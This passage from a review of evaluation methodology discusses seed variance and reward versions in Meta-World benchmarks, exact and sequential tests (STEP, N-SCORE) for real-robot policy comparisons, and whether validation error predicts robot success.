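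The scoring rule may partly explain the gap. If Liu and colleagues followed CAGrad's rule, as their matching settings suggest, 0.80 is a best average value. On a flat curve with independent episodes, runs with a best average value of 0.80 have a peak score of about 0.90, close to the original 0.91. Differences in the code are just as plausible, and the two explanations can only be told apart with the learning curves of the individual runs.

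Liu and colleagues also say that FAMO outperforms their own version of Nash-MTL. The gap in success rate is 0.03, less than half its standard error on either reading. The evidence that FAMO is faster is much stronger than the evidence that it has a higher success rate.

Xiao and colleagues print both Nash-MTL scores. SDMGrad comes second to the original score but ahead of the re-run. Printing both is more informative than choosing one, because it shows readers that the score is in doubt.

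### Two versions of the reward functions

Changing the benchmark itself affects scores much more than differences in seeds and scoring rules do. *Meta-World+* re-ran several methods under both versions of the reward functions, including PaCo, which builds each task's policy by mixing a shared set of network parameters. PaCo's published MT10 score was 85.4%, but in the re-runs it scored 26.2% with one version of the rewards and 73.6% with the other.

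Rewards can have such a large effect because a single policy learns all ten tasks from them. Yu and colleagues warn that if rewards differ in size or structure between tasks, training tends to favor the tasks with the largest rewards, and the learning method can fail to detect that tasks are similar. A method may work well with one version's rewards and badly with the other's, so changing the version can also change which method appears better.

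The 47-point gap between PaCo's two re-runs is too large for noise or the scoring rule to explain. With 200 tests of 50 episodes each, even the peak score of policies with a true success rate of 26.2% would average only about 44%. By comparison, the one-seed and ten-seed scores for multi-headed SAC differ by 27 points, and testing ten times as often raised scores by 3 to 5 points in Sodhani and colleagues' experiment. Lucky seeds, a more generous scoring rule or a difference in the code could each account for the remaining 12 points between PaCo's published score and its better re-run.

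This ranking of causes applies to comparisons across versions. Within a single version, differences between seeds and the reporting of maxima can still reverse the order of methods that are 5 or 10 points apart. The series that copies CARE's rows is probably more consistent about the version than the literature as a whole. Sodhani and colleagues give the exact revision of the Meta-World code they used, and they label their tasks "v1", so later researchers can reproduce the conditions behind the rows they copy. Anyone who trains with the second version needs to run the baselines again.

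### Re-testing language models

Similar problems appeared when researchers began using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning in language models. Each test question is marked right or wrong, just as an episode is marked pass or fail. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested recently published models under one standard procedure and found that reinforcement learning had brought only modest improvements, far below the original claims.

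One of the tests was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so two extra correct answers raise the score by nearly 7 points. A model with a 50% chance on every question has a standard error of 9.1 points when it takes the test once. The seeds here fix the random choices the model makes while writing its answers, not its training, so variation between seeds corresponds to rollout noise in robotics. Averaging ten attempts would reduce the error to 2.9 points, but would not show how well the model does on other questions.

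Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that scores changed with the wording of the prompt, the software and the hardware. These are differences in test conditions, like the two versions of Meta-World's rewards, and extra seeds don't remove them. Some gains remained under the standard procedure. Models trained on worked solutions improved more consistently, including on tests their developers had not used.

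## Physical-robot trials: comparing policies on a few pass-or-fail outcomes

On a physical robot, every trial needs a person to put the objects back, start the policy and judge the result. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at about 10 to 60 trials per setting. Researchers also often test only one trained policy per method, so hardware results usually don't measure differences between seeds.

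### Comparing policies and comparing methods

A test of two saved policies can show that one of them is better at the tested task. It can't show that one training method is better than the other, because a second training run might have produced a much better or worse policy. Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, wrote this limitation as a formula:

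$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{data}) = \int p_{\text{eval}}(\text{success} \mid w)\; p_{\text{train}}(w \mid \text{data})\, dw.$$

Here $w$ denotes the trained network's weights, which depend on the training seed. The team's intervals account for rollout noise in $p_{\text{eval}}$ but not seed variance in $p_{\text{train}}$.

The missing part can be large. Suppose that runs of one method vary as much on hardware as CARE's did in simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.16 in success rate. If the true success rates follow a bell curve, those of two policies from that method will differ by at least 20 percentage points in 38% of cases.

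*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports results for four copies of a model called SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. The copies moved a real robot arm from its rest position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. A researcher who had trained only one of them could have reported a starting rate as low as 20% or as high as 100%.

### Fisher's and Barnard's exact tests

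If policy A succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and policy B in 10 of 20, an exact test can calculate a p-value directly from those counts, without assuming a bell curve.

Fisher's test takes the total of 24 successes as given. If the policies are equally good, every way of distributing those successes over the 40 trials is equally likely, so the probability that A gets exactly $a$ of them is

$$P(a) = \frac{\binom{20}{a}\binom{20}{24-a}}{\binom{40}{24}}.$$

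Summing this probability from $a = 14$ to $a = 20$ gives 0.167. Including equally large gaps in B's favour doubles it, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.33.

In the actual experiment, the total could have been any number from 0 to 40. Barnard's test allows for this by considering all 441 possible pairs of counts and ranking them by the gap divided by its standard error. For every success rate $p$ that the two policies could share, it then calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the largest of these probabilities, which here is 0.23 and occurs when $p$ is about 92%.

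A four-success lead in 20 trials is therefore weak evidence. If the other policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, policy A needs 17 successes for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in either test. With 16, the p-value is 0.096 in Fisher's test and 0.053 in Barnard's.

For true success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of trials per policy that gives an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

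$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 90% | 17 |

Fisher's test is more conservative than this formula and needs about 100 trials per policy to detect the 20-point gap. With 20 trials per policy, it would detect that gap in only 16% of experiments. At five minutes per trial, 91 trials of each policy would take about 15 hours in total.

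### Matched starting positions

Researchers can learn more from the same number of trials by running both policies from the same starting positions. Starts where both succeed or both fail don't indicate which policy is better, so the exact McNemar test uses only those where one succeeds and the other fails. If the policies are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds.

The same totals of 14 and 10 successes can come from very different sets of pairs:

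| Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.45 |

None of the possible pairings of outcomes gives a significant difference, but the evidence that A is better is strongest when A succeeds from every start where B does. A paper that used matched starts should therefore publish all four counts (both succeed, only A succeeds, only B succeeds, both fail), because readers can't recover them from the two success rates.

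As with shared seeds, the more strongly the paired outcomes are correlated, the fewer starts are needed. At a correlation of 0.2, detecting a 20-point gap takes 73 starts instead of 91.

*Mulligan* (2026), on choosing which training data to collect on a robot, tests all policies in a round from the same 50 starting states. The states come from a Sobol sequence, which covers a space more evenly than random draws do, and none appear in the training data. The paper compares the paired pass-or-fail outcomes using the McNemar test. It notes that its real-robot error bars leave out training variability because each policy comes from one training run.

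### Random order and blinding

Even when the objects are matched, other conditions can affect the results. In one of Cowling's tests, the same policies moved the arm in 2 of 50 attempts under dim light and 16 of 50 under brighter light. If a researcher tests one policy in the morning and the other in the evening, the change in light could be mistaken for a difference in skill. Wear on the robot could have a similar effect.

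The TRI team divided its trials into bundles, each with one starting position and one trial of every policy, in random order. Before each trial, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image. The operators didn't know which policy they were running. They decided when to end a trial, so an operator who knew the policy and hoped for a particular result might have given one policy more time.

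Other staff rechecked the scoring of about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot trials and disagreed with the original pass-or-fail result in 2.3% of cases. That rate is small compared with the effect of chance in 50 trials, but it would matter when comparing two policies that both succeed 98% of the time.

The study compared "large behavior models", which first learn from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, with policies trained on only one task. The team ran 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition, 1,800 in all. Across all tasks combined, the large models did significantly better than the single-task policies after further training on the task being tested. But the team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials. After its own trials, the team found that its code had scaled some of the training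 data wrongly. Because of the cost of repeating the real tests, it checked the effect in simulation instead.

The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) objects that the team chose 50 trials "by fiat rather than derivation". By the formula above, 50 trials per policy are enough to detect a 30-point gap but not a 20-point one. The survey also criticises RoboArena, which runs blind pairwise comparisons of policies at seven institutions, for publishing neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

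Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that papers commonly give a success rate with little information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. They recommend reporting these details along with several performance measures, a statistical analysis and a description of how the policy fails. The TRI team went further in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), publishing the outcome of every trial behind its statistical comparisons.

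### Why stopping at a good moment misleads

Because trials are expensive, researchers have a reason to check the results as they arrive and stop once the difference is significant. But an ordinary test's 5% false-positive rate applies only to a single look after a number of trials fixed in advance, and every extra look adds another chance of a false positive. For normally distributed data, testing after each of five equal blocks of trials raises the false-positive rate to about 14%, and after each of ten blocks to about 19%.

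Adding trials after a disappointing result also raises the false-positive rate. If a researcher gets a p-value of 0.08 after 20 trials, runs ten more and tests again, the combined procedure has a false-positive rate above the intended 5%. Snyder and colleagues simulated applying Barnard's test after every trial and found that the rate exceeded 5%.

### STEP: a stopping rule for pass-or-fail results

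A sequential test accounts in advance for repeated checks of the results as trials accumulate. Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, starts from a maximum number of trials per policy and a limit on the false-positive rate. With a maximum of 50 trials and a limit of 5%, STEP spreads the 5% evenly across the trials, at 0.1% each, so the probability of having declared a false difference by the tenth trial is at most 1%.

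The rule uses only each policy's number of successes and the number of trials so far. Before testing begins, a computer calculates which combinations of these counts justify stopping. It works forward one trial at a time, calculating how likely each combination would be if the policies were equally good. It then marks as many combinations as possible for stopping without exceeding the allowance at any of about 100 success rates that the policies might share. Combinations that equally good policies would rarely produce use up little of the allowance, so they are easiest to include. During the experiment, the researcher looks up the current counts after each pair of trials.

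Snyder and colleagues applied the rule to completed hardware experiments:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a spill, familiar and unfamiliar objects | 80% and 28% | 50 | 8 |
| Folding a towel, late and early checkpoint | 92% and 56% | 50 | 19 |
| Carrot on a plate, fewer and more distracting objects | 68% and 59% | 100 | Undecided |
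| Carrot on a plate, OpenVLA and Octo | 76% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |

OpenVLA and Octo are two general-purpose robot-control models. If the last two pairs of rates were the true ones, a reliable decision would require about 500 trials per policy. An undecided result therefore doesn't show that the policies are equally good.

Raising the maximum number of trials adds few trials when the policies' success rates differ widely. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, STEP would have needed 23 trials for the towel task and 13 for the spill task. The paper reports that STEP uses up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. In a simulated comparison over three tasks, STEP used 392 trials per policy, while two earlier methods used 554 and 578.

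STEP assumes independent trials from the same distribution of starting conditions. The towel experiment used only five starting positions, with ten trials each, so its result is better evidence about those five positions than about towel folding in general. It is even harder to keep trials independent when nobody resets the scene. In the factory benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), each job starts with the scene as the previous job left it. The paper concludes that the analysis must either treat a whole run as one observation or account for the dependence between its jobs.

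Early stopping also affects the reported success rates. A test tends to stop when luck has made the gap between the policies look large, so the observed gap is too large on average. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* therefore recommends reporting a confidence sequence after an early stop. A confidence sequence has one interval for each number of trials, and the stated probability is the chance that all the intervals contain the true value.

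### N-SCORE: a stopping rule for graded results

STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. Let $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ be the scores of the new policy and the baseline in the $n$-th pair of trials. The method keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at $X_0 = 1$ and changes after each pair:

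$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr], \qquad 0 \le \xi_n \le 1.$$

We can think of $X_n$ as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes a share $\xi_n$ of it on the new policy in each pair. If the new policy is no better, the expected value of $r_{1,n} - r_{0,n}$ is zero or negative, so the gambler's money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore check after every pair and declare the new policy better as soon as $X_n \ge 20$. For another false-positive limit $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$.

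With pass-or-fail results and a constant stake of 0.5, a pair that only the new policy wins multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a pair that only the baseline wins halves it. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. In the example with seven pairs in A's favour and three in B's, the evidence ends at 2.1. Even if all seven wins came first, it would peak at 17.

N-SCORE adjusts the stake during the experiment, using only the results of earlier pairs. It has no fixed maximum number of trials, but the pairs must be independent. The two scores within a pair may be correlated, because the argument depends only on their average difference. Experimenters can therefore use matched starting positions.

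The guarantee limits how often the test declares a difference when the new policy is no better. The paper's main theorem is instead worded as a bound on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared a difference. Ville's inequality doesn't bound that probability, which also depends on how often new policies are better.

*Beyond Binary Success* reanalyzed data from the TRI team's five most complex real-robot tasks, which had 50 trials per policy. It applied STEP to the success results and N-SCORE to progress scores, which measure the share of a task's steps that the robot completed.

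| Task | Success, STEP | Progress, N-SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Install a bicycle brake rotor | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cut an apple | Undecided | 29 |
| Clean up litter | Undecided | 36 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Set a breakfast table | 15 | 12 |
| Total trials, both policies | 376 | 286 |

The fixed design used 500 trials. N-SCORE would have needed 43% fewer and STEP 25% fewer. The paper's headline reduction of 70% comes from simulated tasks, where N-SCORE needed 598 trials instead of 2,000 and STEP needed 1,280.

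Most of N-SCORE's advantage over STEP comes from the progress scores. When N-SCORE used only success and failure, it needed 388 hardware trials, slightly more than STEP. WSR, an older sequential method, needed 260 trials with the progress scores, fewer than N-SCORE. N-SCORE did better than WSR on other data, including simulated control tasks scored by reward.

### What graded scores add and what they depend on

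A progress score, such as the share of steps completed, distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. This helps most when success is rare. Suppose a task has six steps and an attempt ends at the first failure. A policy that completes each step with probability 0.5 finishes the task in 1.6% of attempts, and one that completes each step with probability 0.6 finishes in 4.7%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 490 trials per policy if only full successes are counted, but about 180 if the share of steps completed is used.

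However, someone has to choose the steps and their weights, and that choice can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy always completes the first three of six steps and then fails, while another finishes the task in 40% of attempts and completes no steps in the rest. With equal weights, they score 0.50 and 0.40. If the last step counts for half of the total and the other five for a tenth each, the same attempts score 0.30 and 0.40, which reverses the ranking.

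*Beyond Binary Success* gave every step equal weight and used steps defined before the trials. This prevents researchers from choosing weights to suit the result, but it doesn't make a grasp as valuable as a finished task. Judging intermediate steps can also add errors. In the TRI team's review, staff disagreed on 6.3% of all scoring questions, compared with 2.3% of those about success.

Using progress scores to decide faster may also change what is being compared. In the apple-cutting task, the progress scores showed that the more broadly trained policy got further, but the success results didn't show that it finished more often. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) supports using progress scores for long tasks if researchers also report success.

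### Validation error as a substitute for trials

Zhu and colleagues chose checkpoints for their physical robot using validation error, which is the prediction error on unseen demonstrations. Measuring it would take much less work than running any of these tests.

Cowling tested how well it predicts success for four policy types, ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The policies trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and Cowling compared 82 checkpoints in 930 real trials. Most checkpoints got ten trials each, so a condition with four seeds had 40 trials.

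The table gives rank correlations between validation error and success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations with the initial idle time removed.

| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Checkpoints trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
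| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

More demonstrations reduced validation error and increased success, which explains the correlations in the first column. Among checkpoints trained on the same data, no correlation was statistically significant, though ten trials per checkpoint are too few to rule out a weak relationship. But the four SmolVLA seeds that started in between 2 and 10 of their ten attempts had validation errors within about 1% of each other, so validation error did not reflect this large difference in behaviour.

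Validation error also ranked the kinds of policy almost backwards. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. This comparison is partly unfair, because Cowling measured errors over 24 future steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts.

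The most common failure was the arm never moving, which happened in 96% of trials with Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed data and 47% with SmolVLA. Validation error can't detect this failure, because the person in a demonstration always starts moving eventually, and staying still even matches the correct action in the idle frames at the beginning. When Cowling cut those frames from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, while validation error got slightly worse. The two errors aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of frames, but neither reflected the improvement.

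In SmolVLA trials where the arm started, validation error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. Cowling therefore recommends separately reporting how often the arm starts and how often it succeeds after starting.

The study covers one task on one arm, and the robot trials took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. Only the final checkpoint of each run was tested on the robot, so the study doesn't show whether validation error can be used to pick the best checkpoint within a run. Validation error couldn't replace real trials for choosing between seeds or between kinds of policy.
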